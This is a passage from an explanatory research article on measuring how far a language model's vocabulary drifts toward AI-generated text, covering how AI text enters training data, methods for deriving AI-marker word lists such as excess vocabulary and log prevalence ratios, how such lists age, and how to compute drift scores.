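# Measuring how far a language model's words and concepts have moved toward AI-generated text

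## What does it mean for a model to drift toward AI-generated text?

A language model continues a text by assigning a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far, and drawing one. In training, a developer adjusts the internal numbers that determine these probabilities until the model's predictions fit a large body of text. People used to write nearly all of that text, but language models now write a growing part of it. A model trained on their output may start to use the words, phrases and ideas typical of it. Drift is the change in how often the model uses them after training compared with before, and it is positive when the model moves toward AI-generated text.

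Moltbook is an online forum where the posts are written by AI agents, programs that run on language models and act with little supervision. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) trained an existing model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, further on about 232,000 of those posts. The paper tested the model's truthfulness and behaviour but did not count its words. To give an invented example, if the agents wrote "emergence" 200 times per million words, and the model wrote it 40 times per million words before the training and 90 times after, the model would have moved toward the agents' vocabulary. These counts alone would not show what caused the move, or whether it was toward these agents in particular or toward AI writing in general.

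### How training changes the odds of a word

At each position in a training text, the model assigns some probability p to the word that comes next, and the training procedure computes a penalty of −log p, which is larger the less probable the model rated that word. The procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty.

If the training text uses a certain word a fraction q of the time in one kind of context, and the model gives it probability p, then, averaged over many examples, training changes that word's score in proportion to q − p. If forum posts use the word 3% of the time and the model gives it a 1% probability, training raises its score, by less and less as the probability approaches 3%. Because the probabilities must sum to one, other words become less likely overall. This happens whether the word carries information or is a verbal tic. The model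 uses the same parameters in every context, so a habit learned from forum posts can later appear in a cover letter, though it may not.

Language models are usually trained in stages. Pretraining on a large, mixed body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Further training to follow instructions and suit human preferences turns it into an instruct model, the kind used in chatbots. Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model, usually on much less text.

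An instruct model already writes recognisable AI prose before anyone trains it on a new batch of AI text, so it starts from a different place than a base model. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, gave base and instruct versions of several models the same human-written openings and kept only continuations close in length to the human author's own. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 9.2% of the base models' continuations as AI-written and 98.5% of the instruct models'.

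*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) summarises work by Juzek and Ward, who concluded that training on human preferences is a more likely source of words such as "delve" than the pretraining data. If they are right, a model can come to sound more like an AI without being trained on any AI-generated text, so any measured drift may come from preference training instead.

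In distillation, one model (the student) trains on the outputs of another (the teacher). Developers do this to pass on abilities, but the student can also pick up the teacher's habits. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) tested this with a teacher whose written reasoning was in Spanish, a trait with no bearing on the task. The students picked up the Spanish in most set-ups. The exception was when the student wrote the practice text, the teacher only scored it, and the scoring penalised the student heavily for writing text to which the teacher assigned low probability, but only lightly for leaving out text to which it assigned high probability. When the teacher wrote the practice text, the students picked up the Spanish even under this scoring. Whether a model drifts toward a source it is exposed to therefore depends partly on the training method.

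### How AI text reaches training data

Developers put some AI-generated text into training data on purpose. One way is distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, and *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) notes that practitioners already do this with strong competing models. Developers also use synthetic data, text that a model generates for training, in quantities that are now very large. For the model in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which about 6.5 trillion were rephrased web pages. Rephrasing matters for drift because the subject matter still comes from the original page while the wording comes from the model. *It's All Training* (2026) describes an open pretraining collection made only of synthetic text.

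A developer can also train a model on its own outputs or those of its predecessors. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes the known risk that the text converges on the most common patterns and becomes less varied with each round.

Other AI text enters training data without anyone choosing it. Platforms where AI agents post are a new source, and *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) counts 3.1 million posts from about 100 days on one of them, Moltbook. The largest uncontrolled source is the ordinary web, which developers copy in bulk through crawls, automated sweeps that save the text of public pages.

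The best estimate of how much of the web is AI-written comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, October 2026). The study sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive used in many training sets, across 71 snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. In the last snapshot, an estimated 23.6% of eligible pages contained text that AI had generated or edited (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

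Counting the pages that a detector flags would not give this number, because detectors err both ways. If a detector catches a fraction s of AI pages and wrongly flags a fraction e of human ones, and the true AI share is θ, then the flagged share is

f = θs + (1 − θ)e, which gives θ = (f − e) / (s − e).

With an e of 4.5% and an s of 72.5%, both close to what the study measured for its main detector on English text, a flagged share of 25% would imply a true share of about 30%. The main difficulty is estimating e and s. For e, Visokay and colleagues used 30 snapshots from before 2022, when hardly any web text came from a language model, so nearly every flag was a mistake. The rate was 4.5% on purely English pages and 28.5% on pages that mixed English with another language. They estimated s from collections of text of known origin. They then used a statistical model to correct the flagged share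 separately for different kinds of page, and included the uncertainty about both error rates in the final interval.

That interval still understates the uncertainty. The estimate stayed between 22.3% and 24.2% across the alternative models that let detector accuracy shift once after 2021 and let the AI share change over time. Without the accuracy shift, it rose to 27.7%, but that model fitted the data much worse. In a pilot that let the false-positive rate vary from snapshot to snapshot, the estimate ranged from 9% to 22%. The second detector was also a weak check, since it agreed with only 8–13% of the main detector's recent flags. A fair reading is that the AI share is roughly a quarter, based mostly on one detector.

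The study sorted websites into tiers by how many other well-linked sites link to them. The two least connected tiers (small businesses, local clubs, personal pages) account for 78.8% of the increase in AI-generated text since December 2021. This is partly because they hold 70.5% of the pages, but the AI share also rose faster there, by 24.0 percentage points compared with 16.0 elsewhere. In August 2026, the AI share was 27.5% in the least connected tier and 11.6% in the most connected one.

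The amount of AI text in a training set therefore depends on how the developer selects pages. A developer who favours well-linked sites will take in less AI text than one who samples pages evenly, and since developers filter heavily, 23.6% is not the AI share of any particular training set. The study also excludes pages with under 500 characters of text and everything behind a login, so it does not cover most social media.

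Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) reached a lower figure with a simpler count. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, they found signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026, and on over a third of those published after ChatGPT's release. They did not correct for detector error, and they used a different pool of pages. Visokay and colleagues calculate that their detector would flag 13–19% of a comparable pool, which closes much, but not all, of the gap.

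All of this measures the supply of AI-generated text. Visokay and colleagues expect that future models could come to write less like people and more like earlier models, but they did not train a model to test this.

### What to compare with what

Testing that expectation takes five bodies of text. The table continues the made-up example.

| Body of text | What it is | "Emergence" per million words |
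|---|---|---|
| Human reference | Writing by people, preferably from before late 2022 | 10 |
| Source | The AI-generated text under study, or the model that wrote it | 200 |
| Starting model | Output of the model before the training | 40 |
| Trained model | Output of the same model after training on the source | 90 |
| Control model | Output of the same starting model after the same training on matched text from elsewhere | 55 |

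A marker is an item that the source uses much more often than a stated reference does, and "emergence" is a marker relative to the human reference. The date of the human reference matters because the web is changing. Bestvater and colleagues found that, on pages published since ChatGPT's release, the use of a list of AI-favoured words rose from about 12 to 26 per 10,000 words between early 2023 and early 2026. An AI habit would look more ordinary than it is if it were measured against the web of 2026.

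The starting model already uses the word four times as often as people do. If we compared the trained model only with human writing, we would attribute the whole gap of 80 to the new training, but 30 of it was there before, so the drift is 50.

Only about 35 of that 50 can be attributed to the source, because the control model rose by 15 without seeing any of the agents' posts. Perhaps training on any forum chatter favours abstract nouns. Brach and colleagues ran such a control for truthfulness rather than words. After their heaviest training on Moltbook posts, the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell from 36.6% to 18.7%. The same training on an equal number of Reddit posts lowered it to 21.4%, so only 2.7 points of the 17.9-point drop can be attributed to the text being AI-written.

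### Changed, more AI-like, or more like this source

"The model has drifted" can be a weak claim or a much stronger one. The weakest version is that training changed the model's word use. Almost any training does that, and the change need not be toward AI-generated text.

A stronger claim is that the model has become more like AI text in general. This assumes that a general AI style exists, and the evidence for one is decent but narrow. In *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text*, Terčon and Dobrovoljc (2025) reviewed 44 studies and found fair agreement that AI text is more formal than human text and uses a smaller vocabulary. But 40 of the studies looked at English, 25 used GPT-3.5, which is now old, and only 9 tried more than one prompt. The style also changes over time. Studies from 2023 in that review found fewer dashes in AI text than in human text, whereas Bestvater and colleagues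 list the em dash among the signs of AI writing in 2026. A model could therefore look more or less AI-like depending on the year of the AI text it is compared with.

The most specific claim is that the model has become more like one particular source, which requires it to have drifted further toward that source than toward comparable ones. This seems to happen. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026), students of three different teachers tended to reproduce their own teacher's sentence patterns, and recurring patterns remained after the researchers removed formatting labels that a student might simply copy.

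Neither of the two stronger claims implies the other. The student models that began to reason in Spanish had moved toward their teacher, but Spanish is not characteristic of AI text in general. A model that starts using "delve" more often has moved toward a habit that many models share, so the change is weak evidence of whose text it trained on.

A drift score also doesn't measure whether the model has got better or worse. Fluency (how grammatical and coherent the text is) and accuracy (how often the answers are correct) can change while the vocabulary stays the same, and vice versa. In the distillation experiment, a student model could match the performance its teacher's guidance supported without adopting the Spanish.

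### Measuring a model is not detecting a document

AI detectors are used to judge whether a machine wrote a text. Someone measuring drift already knows the model wrote the text, and wants to find out how the model's writing habits compare with those in the other four bodies of text. They can generate as much text from the model as they need for the comparison.

A single essay reveals almost nothing about how often a model uses a word. At 40 uses per million words, "emergence" would appear in about one 500-word essay in fifty, and at 10 per million in one in two hundred. A million words from each model would be enough to tell the two rates apart easily. An error in a drift score distorts an average, but wrongly flagging a single text as AI-generated can harm the person who wrote it. In October 2026, as Visokay and colleagues recount, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story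 under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI.

Detectors can still be used to study models. Anand and colleagues use them to measure how far apart two styles are, not to prove who wrote a text. But detectors are limited as a measure of drift. If a detector already flags 98.5% of an instruct model's output, that rate can rise very little, however much more AI text the model is trained on. Counts of particular words and phrases do not have this limit, and they also show which habits have changed.

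## How are the words characteristic of AI text found, and how long do the lists last?

Measuring drift by counting words requires a list of words characteristic of AI text, such as "delve" or "tapestry". Researchers derive these lists from data, because a list made from memory contains whatever its author happened to notice, often in models that few people still use. They compare human writing before and after chatbots appeared, a model's continuation of a text with the human original, or a model's output with human text in general. The studies below supply words for these lists and show how quickly the words go out of date, but none measures how far a model moves when trained on AI text.

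### Comparing usage before and after chatbots appeared

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If a word's use had been steady for years and jumped soon after that date, chatbots are a plausible cause. *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) builds a method on this idea. The term "excess vocabulary" is modelled on excess mortality, the number of deaths above what earlier years would predict. The data are 14.4 million abstracts published between 2010 and mid-2024, taken from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers.

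For each word, they computed the share p of a year's abstracts that contain it at least once. They then projected what that share would have been without chatbots. For a target year Y, the projection is

q = p(Y−2) + 2 · max(p(Y−2) − p(Y−3), 0).

The projection for 2024 takes the word's share in 2022 and adds twice its growth from 2021 to 2022. It skips 2023 because ChatGPT may already have affected that year. If the word was declining, the formula sets the growth to zero, so the projection never falls below the 2022 share. This makes the method cautious, since a word that stops declining shows no excess.

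The researchers measured excess in two ways, as the gap p − q and as the ratio p/q, where p is the share of abstracts that contain a word and q is the projected share. If 1.0% of abstracts contained a word in 2021 and 1.2% did in 2022, the projection for 2024 is 1.6%. If 4.0% of the 2024 abstracts contain the word, the gap is 2.4 percentage points and the ratio is 2.5. The ratio is useful for finding rare words, such as "delves", which was 28 times as common in 2024 as projected. The gap is useful for finding common words, such as "potential", which appeared in 4.5 percentage points more abstracts than projected but would not stand out by its ratio.

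Neither number shows that a chatbot was involved. In 2017 the ratio for "zika" was 40.4, higher than the one for "delves", because of an epidemic. Kobak and colleagues therefore took all 829 words that showed a large excess in any year from 2013 to 2024 and, with the years hidden, sorted them by hand into content words, such as "masks", and style words, such as "intricate". The excess words of the Covid years were almost all content words, mostly nouns. Those of 2024 were almost all style words, and two thirds of these 319 style words were verbs. A new disease can explain a sudden rise in "respiratory", but it is hard to think of anything but a new writing tool that would make biomedical researchers in every field start to write "showcasing".

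The gap also gives a minimum for how many abstracts a language model helped to write. If "potential" appears in 4.5 percentage points more abstracts than expected, and the surplus comes from chatbots, then chatbots helped to write at least 4.5% of abstracts. Grouping 222 of the rarer style words raised this minimum to 11.1%, and a separate group of ten common words gave 11.0%. The journal version, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, put it at 13.5% for 2024. These figures describe AI assistance in a human literature, not a change in any model, though the style words behind them can serve as markers.

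The method needs no AI-generated text, so nobody has to guess which chatbots scientists use or how they prompt them. But it assumes that each word's frequency would otherwise have continued along a straight line. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* tested its own version of the method on years before ChatGPT, when the true excess was zero, and still found an apparent excess of 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points for a single word. An excess of that size is therefore little evidence of AI use.

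The method also assumes that models favour the words that rose, without examining any model's output. The Korean study tested this assumption too, by having five models write 1,437 abstracts. Of 27 words and constructions that had risen in real abstracts, 24 appeared in the models' abstracts about as often as in real ones from 2026, or more often. Lists of favoured words leave out the words that models avoid, which are also part of their style. Plain expressions such as *araboda* ("look into") had fallen to a quarter of the expected level in real abstracts, and the models hardly used most of the words that had fallen.

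The main limitation of excess vocabulary for measuring drift is that it mixes the output of every chatbot scientists used, after they had edited it. It can show what AI-assisted writing looked like in a given field and year, but not what is characteristic of one model or of the posts on a site like Moltbook.

### Having a model finish human sentences

A list for one model has to come from that model's output. But if the model writes about gardening and the human reference texts are about football, gardening words will fill the top of the list. One way to avoid this is to give the model the first half of a human text, let it write the rest, and compare its continuation with the human's second half. Both continuations then share a subject, a genre and an opening.

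Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, did this with news text. The news collection stores its sentences in shuffled order, so Juzek split sentences rather than whole articles. The steps for each language were:

1. Take up to 100,000 sentences from 2020 and 2021 and split each one near the middle, leaving at least 12 words on either side.
2. Have GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, continue each first half.
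3. Reduce every word to its dictionary form and label its part of speech, so that "delves" and "delved" count together, while "patient" the noun and "patient" the adjective count separately.
4. Count how many of the model's continuations contain each word within a window of 12 words, and do the same for the human second halves.
5. Divide the word's prevalence in the model's continuations, ℓ_M, by its prevalence in the human ones, ℓ_H, and take the natural logarithm.

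The result is the log prevalence ratio,

LPR(w) = ln( ℓ_M(w) / ℓ_H(w) ).

A score of 0 means that the model and the human journalists used the word equally often. A score of 0.7 means that the model used it about twice as often, and a score of 4.6 about a hundred times as often. Juzek added a half to every count, so that a word with a human count of zero still gets a finite score, and did not score words that occurred in fewer than 20 of the model's continuations. These are some of the top ten English words:

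| Word | Human continuations with the word (of 100,000) | Model continuations with the word (of 100,000) | LPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| additionally | 0 | 421 | 6.74 |
| emphasize | 16 | 5,180 | 5.75 |
| revolutionize | 0 | 59 | 4.78 |
| captivated | 1 | 94 | 4.14 |
| personalize | 1 | 74 | 3.91 |

The model used "emphasize" in about one in nineteen continuations. The French list includes *captiver* ("captivate", 139 against 0) and *palpable* (129 against 3). Words with similar meanings recur across languages. Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" were among the 200 highest-scoring words in 24 of the 34 languages, and nouns meaning "importance" or "priority" in 20.

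Some entries are probably errors. The plural nouns *testigos* ("witnesses") and *organizaciones* ("organisations") head the Spanish list. Both have a human count of zero, which is implausible for *organizaciones* in 100,000 Spanish news sentences. The software should have reduced both words to the singular, but it probably failed to do so more often in the model's text than in the journalists'. These errors can't be spotted from the scores alone, so someone who reads the language should check the top of any list before using it.

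The method assumes that the way a model finishes a news sentence resembles the way it writes elsewhere, which is partly true. Of 27 words that earlier work found overused in scientific English, 22 were also overused in the English news continuations. The five exceptions included "realm" and "surpass". Juzek compared the order of the words on different lists using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Drawing a different sample of sentences gave a correlation of about 0.96 for English. The instructions also matter somewhat. Removing the general instructions that preceded each request gave a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.99 for a similar pair of runs that kept them.

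Changing the model matters far more. The list from GPT-4.1-mini correlated at 0.92 with one from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo and at 0.85 with one from Anthropic's Claude Haiku, but at only 0.46 with one from Google's Gemini. A GPT list could therefore miss much of the drift in a model trained on Gemini's output.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) used a variant of this design in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. They asked GPT models to polish, improve or rephrase human texts, and scored each word by how much more likely it was to appear in the edited version than in the original. The texts all predated ChatGPT and ranged from scientific abstracts and Wikipedia articles to office emails and school essays, so the score depends less on any one genre. An edited text stays even closer to the subject of the human original than a continuation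 does. But the model also keeps many of the original words when it edits, so the score shows which words it swaps in, and perhaps not which ones it would choose when writing from scratch.

### Dividing model frequency by human frequency

The simplest approach is to let a model write freely and compare the result with a large body of human text. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, did this to find the clichés of several models, which they then trained the models to avoid. Each model wrote 2,000 pieces in response to creative writing prompts from Reddit. For a word or phrase x, the researchers computed

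ρ(x) = f_LLM(x) / f_human(x),

where f is how frequent x is in the model's text and in the human text. For single words, the human frequencies came from wordfreq, a general table of word frequencies. For phrases of two or three words, they came from Reddit stories and the old books of Project Gutenberg.

The name "Elara" was 85,513 times as frequent in stories by gemma-3-12b, an open model from Google, as in human text. "Unsettlingly" was 3,833 times as frequent and "shimmered" 2,882 times. Once small words such as "against" and "his" were removed, the phrase "heart hammered ribs" was 1,192 times as frequent.

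The ratios are so large because their denominators are so small. Suppose a model writes a name 100 times per million words, and people write it once per billion. The ratio is 100,000. If the human text contained the name twice per billion words, the ratio would fall to 50,000, although the model had not changed. If the human text didn't contain it, the ratio would be undefined. A model that used a common word 10,000 times per million words, where people use it 5,000 times, would get a ratio of only 2, even though it used the word 5,000 more times per million words than people do. So the ratio for "Elara" mostly shows that people hardly ever write the name, and it does not make "Elara" a marker 22 times as good as "unsettlingly".

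The log prevalence ratio has the same weakness in a milder form. In Juzek's English list, "revolutionize" is third, with a human count of zero. If a single journalist in the sample had used it, its score would have dropped from 4.78 to 3.68, and it would have been tenth at best. Requiring a minimum human count removes the least stable words, but it also removes words that people never use, including some of the most distinctive. Reporting the difference in frequency next to the ratio takes no extra effort and shows which markers make up a larger share of the text.

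For single words, the Antislop ratio also compares different kinds of text. The models wrote fiction, while wordfreq describes language in general. Words such as "stammered" (2,043 times) and "shimmered" are common in stories and rare elsewhere, so part of their ratio comes from genre, and human novelists would get high ratios too. The ratios for phrases have less of this problem because the human text used for comparison was stories and books.

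### Topic words, names and hand-picking

"Zika" and "shimmered" both scored high because the two bodies of text compared in each case differed in more than whether a machine wrote them. This is a serious problem for measuring drift. AI agents on a forum write a lot about being AI agents, so words like "agent" and "prompt" would probably score high on a list made from their posts. A model trained on those posts would use these words more often, but so would a model trained on human posts about AI agents. Using the list, this change of subject would be counted as a change toward AI-generated text.

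Sorting words into style and content helps, but the estimate depends on how strict the sorting is. The Korean study estimated from a set of marker words that a language model had processed at least 33.0% of abstracts in 2026. It then had three language models independently label each word as style or topic. When it kept only the words that all three labeled as style, the estimate fell to 14.7%. When it kept the full set and compared each abstract with the most similar older one from the same journal, the estimate was 34.1%. The 34.1% estimate suggests that changing subjects explain little of the rise, and that the strict sorting removed many real markers along with the topic words. Matching texts by subject, where possible, is probably safer than sorting the words.

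Names need separate treatment. Several models habitually use the name "Elara", and a model that began to use it after training would have picked it up from its source. But the name can only appear in a story that needs one, so it doesn't help measure essays or forum posts, and in fiction a single character's name can occur dozens of times and outweigh everything else on the list. A marker word can also be a name. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) tracked "tapestry" through 44 years of papers from CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. The word peaked in 1995, when researchers were studying software called Tapestry.

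Words from boilerplate can also get onto a list. When a journal starts adding a copyright line or citation notice to its abstracts, every word in that text suddenly becomes more common, so Kobak and colleagues removed such text from about 270,000 abstracts.

Picking words by hand distorts a list in a less visible way. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) took its 34 target words from earlier research that favoured words with the largest rises or the most attention in the literature. Such a list will show a strong effect in the texts it came from, partly because some of the largest rises happened by chance. Automatic selection has the same problem if the same texts are used to choose the words and to measure them. The Korean study avoided this by choosing its words in one half of the journals and measuring them in the other.

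### How lists expire

Even a carefully made list describes the models of a particular time. Kosch and colleagues took 17 words that other researchers had identified as typical of AI-assisted abstracts and counted them in the full text of 14,262 CHI papers. Eleven of the 17 more than doubled in frequency between 2021–2022 and 2024, while five ordinary connecting words stayed level or declined. By 2026, only six of the 17 were more than twice as frequent as in 2021–2022.

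"Delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. "Intricate", "realm" and "showcase" followed a similar path. "Underscore" kept rising over the same years, from 0.12 to 0.83 to 1.23, and "emphasize" and "nuance" also stayed up. Papers that never mentioned language models used "delve" almost as often (0.59) as those that did (0.76), so the 2024 spike did not come from researchers quoting chatbots in papers about chatbots.

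The words may have declined because authors learned to delete them or because the models changed, and the two explanations have different consequences for measuring drift. In support of the first, Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" began to fall in the abstracts of physics, mathematics and computer science preprints soon after people pointed it out in early 2024, while the less conspicuous "significant" kept rising. Kosch and colleagues prefer the second, because authors cut back on some AI-associated words but not others. That argument is weak, since authors may have heard about only some of the words.

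But there is also more direct evidence that the models changed, so both explanations are probably right. When Yakura and colleagues had different GPT models edit the same kinds of human text, GPT-5 had a much weaker preference for "delve" than the 2023 models. In the Korean study, the excess words also changed between 2025 and 2026, and a Korean model released in late 2024 still used the words that had peaked that year.

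Models' vocabulary has changed as well as authors', so a list from 2023 is wrong about text from newer models. Suppose someone trains a model on text from GPT-5 and measures drift by counting "delve". The trained model might use the word less than before, so the old list would show it moving away from AI text even though it had moved toward GPT-5's writing.

Long lists probably age better than short ones, because words that are becoming more common can make up for those that are fading. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) used 379 marker words and found an excess of AI-associated vocabulary in 89% of biomedical papers by the end of 2025, although "delve" had by then been in decline for well over a year.

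Including grammatical patterns may also make a list last longer, because a writer can delete "delve" more easily than change how they build sentences. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) studies the rise of antithesis, which sets one idea against another, in papers on language technology. Paech and colleagues found that some models use sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" up to 6.3 times as often as human writers do. That ratio is small compared with the one for "Elara", but the pattern can appear in any kind of text.

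Patterns are harder to count, though, and there is no reason to think they are permanent. In CHI papers, for example, the rate of dashes of all kinds stayed between 0.68 and 1.41 per 1,000 words for over four decades, then reached 2.08 in 2026. Kosch and colleagues could see this only after counting every way of typing a dash together, because the em dash character alone appeared and vanished from year to year in the older papers, depending on how the papers were scanned. The rise also comes from a single year, so it may not last.

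### How human usage moves

A list can also go out of date because people change how they write. Juzek compared how often the 20 highest-scoring words in each language appeared in real news in 2020–2021, before ChatGPT, and in 2023–2024, after its release. Their frequency rose by 15.1% on average, and by 25.5% in English. Words that the model and the journalists had used equally often became 4.5% less frequent on average.

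The results ranged from a rise of 88.9% in Romanian to a fall of 33.2% in Persian. Some of this variation may come from changes in which websites the collection covers, because Juzek could not control for them. The size of the effect also depends on the length of the list. With 50 words per language instead of 20, the average rise was 9.9%.

Some of those news articles may be AI-written, so the rise doesn't show that journalists had started to prefer these words. Speech is better evidence, because people cannot paste a chatbot's words into an unscripted conversation. The July 2026 version of the study by Yakura and colleagues covers 824,634 podcast episodes, which a classifier had screened for spontaneous speech. The researchers compared each word that GPT models favoured with a group of words that the models neither favoured nor avoided. They weighted the words in the group so that their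 combined use closely matched that of the favoured word before ChatGPT's release. Any gap that opened afterwards is the estimated effect of ChatGPT.

In science and technology podcasts, people used "delve" 44% more than the comparison predicted in months 13 to 18 after ChatGPT's release (95% interval 22% to 63%). The figure was 9% in a sample from all kinds of podcasts and slightly negative in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that GPT models favoured most, 28 rose. The researchers found no such effect when they repeated the test with earlier, made-up release dates, so it is unlikely that the words were already rising.

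Use of "delve" later fell to 15% below the prediction in science and technology and 35% below it in the general sample. Some speakers probably began to avoid the word, because if they had only stopped hearing it from chatbots, they would likely have returned to their old habits rather than using it even less. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated.

To test whether talking to a chatbot is enough to cause such a change, the researchers ran an experiment with 496 people. Each played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms for an object, such as "mug" rather than "cup". The participants then did three minutes of unrelated puzzles before describing new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and the alternative in 23%. Only 15 people noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment can't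 show how long the effect lasts, because it ended within the same session.

Anderson and colleagues found a similar but weaker result with far less data, 22.1 million words from 17 podcasts. The use of AI-associated words rose moderately overall between 2019–2021 and 2023–2025, while the use of their synonyms barely changed. But the use of "crucial" fell by 25% and "realm" by 18%. "Crucial" was one of the words whose use had risen most clearly in biomedical abstracts, so a word can become more common in one kind of human language while becoming less common in another.

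Not every change in human writing comes from AI. Comas-Forgas and colleagues compiled 15 verbs they considered suspicious in paper titles. For decades, fewer than 4% of CHI titles contained any of them. The share reached 5.4% in 2020, before anyone at CHI could have used a chatbot, and 14.7% in 2025. Without the older data, one could easily attribute the whole rise to AI.

Changes in human usage affect which words count as markers. In English news, "emphasize" went from 17.9 uses per million words in 2020–2021 to 25.7 in 2023–2024. A model that used it 100 times per million words would use it 5.6 times as often as the older news and 3.9 times as often as the newer news. A weaker marker could drop off the list even if the model's writing stayed the same. A model trained only on recent human text may also pick up some AI-associated words from it, because people now use them more. Yakura and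 colleagues conclude that human language is no longer an independent baseline for judging AI-generated text.

### How to build a list for measuring drift

The human reference should therefore come from before late 2022, and preferably span several years, to show which words were already becoming more common. Because an old reference doesn't cover recent subjects, the names of new products and events will look like markers of AI text. Having the source model continue old human texts avoids most of this problem, because it keeps the model on the old subjects.

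The marker words should come from the source. Published lists are a reasonable first check, but they describe other models, usually older ones, and often a different genre. A fixed collection such as the Moltbook posts can't be prompted to continue a text. The nearest equivalent is to compare the posts with human forum posts from before late 2022 on the most similar subjects available, then have people sort the top words into style and content without knowing which set of posts each word came from. It also helps to choose the words from one half of the Moltbook posts and check them on the other half, and to finalize the list before looking at the trained model's output.

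A list needs a record of which model version produced the text and when, what instructions the model had, and which years and genres the human reference covers. If every source gets a new list, scores from different years can't be compared directly. Keeping an old list alongside the new one solves part of this problem. The old list shows whether a familiar habit such as "delve" has faded, and the new one shows how close the trained model has come to its source.

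## How are counts turned into a drift score?

A drift score compares the counts of markers in texts written by the starting model and the trained model. But the two sets of texts can differ for reasons other than the training, and a few unusual texts can dominate the counts. The words that appear to have changed most also depend on whether the score uses the difference between the counts or their ratio.

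*Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (Juzek, Ming and Hernandez, 2026) describes a procedure that deals with several of these problems. It compares models with human authors, so its scores measure how far a model's vocabulary is from human usage rather than how far training has moved it. Most of the steps can also be used to measure drift.

### Keeping everything except the training the same

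Juzek and colleagues applied the half-text method from Juzek's news study to 42,000 PubMed abstracts from 2012 to 2021, with twelve models writing the second halves. Identical prompts keep the subject the same, so the starting model and the trained model also need identical prompts, along with the same surrounding instructions. When Juzek removed the general instructions, the ranking of overused words changed even more in Czech (a correlation of 0.83 with the original ranking) than in English.

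The decoding settings determine how a program picks each next word from the model's probabilities. The most important setting is the temperature. At 1, the program draws words in proportion to their probabilities, and at 0 it always takes the most likely word. Juzek and colleagues used 0 so that others could reproduce the texts, but at that setting a small change in probability can look like a large change in behaviour, or like none. For example, if a model gives "show" a probability of 55% in some context and "highlight" 45%, it always writes "show" there at temperature 0. If training swaps the two probabilities, it always writes "highlight" instead.

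Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to make results less noisy. In one of Miller's examples, lowering it from 1 to 0 raises the same model's average score on a set of true-or-false questions from two thirds to three quarters. The effect on word lists may be modest. When Juzek tried temperatures between 0 and 0.7, the ranking of the 200 words the model used most hardly changed (correlations of at least 0.976). But how often the model uses each word could still change, so the safest choice is to test both versions at the temperature at which people actually use the model.

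Many newer models can also be set to reason in writing before they answer. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, compared Qwen3.5-9B trained on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful with the same model trained only on correct advice, measuring behaviour, not vocabulary. On questions about self-interest, the harmful training lowered the share of acceptable answers by about 1 percentage point when the model reasoned first, which could be chance, and by 30 points when it did not. Word use may depend less on reasoning, but a comparison would be hard to interpret if only one of the two models reasoned. Kaplan's readings for the same unmodified model also differed by up to 3 points between server instances, so both models should run on the same instance.

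Any word is likely to appear more often in a longer text, so Juzek and colleagues kept every model's continuation between 120 and 200 tokens. They then cleaned the human and model texts by the same rules, removing chat phrases such as "Certainly, here is", passages stuck in a loop, and anything after the end of the abstract. GPT-4.1-mini did part of the cleaning, with instructions to delete text and never rephrase it, because rephrasing would have added its own overused words. Cleaning also removes some evidence of drift, such as a trained model's new habit of opening with "Certainly", so the raw text is worth scoring too.

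The forms of a word can be counted separately or together. Juzek and colleagues counted dictionary forms, which combines the small counts for "highlights", "highlighted" and "highlighting" into a larger, more reliable one. This can also hide a change in a single form, such as a new habit of ending sentences with "highlighting the need for further research". Either method works if the same software processes all the texts.

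### Rate and prevalence

A marker's rate is how often it occurs in a fixed number of words, and its prevalence is the share of texts that contain it. The rate includes every occurrence, so one repetitive text can distort it.

*Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) gives an extreme case from 409 works of British fiction. Male authors used the name "Matilda" 56.7 times per million words, and female authors used it 20.2 times. A chi-square test, which treats every word as an independent draw, puts the probability of such a gap arising by chance below 0.0001. But all 408 of the men's uses come from just one of their 203 texts, while the name appears in four of the 206 texts by women, so its prevalence is higher among the women's texts. Neither difference means much, and a test that treats whole texts as its units gives a probability of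 0.78.

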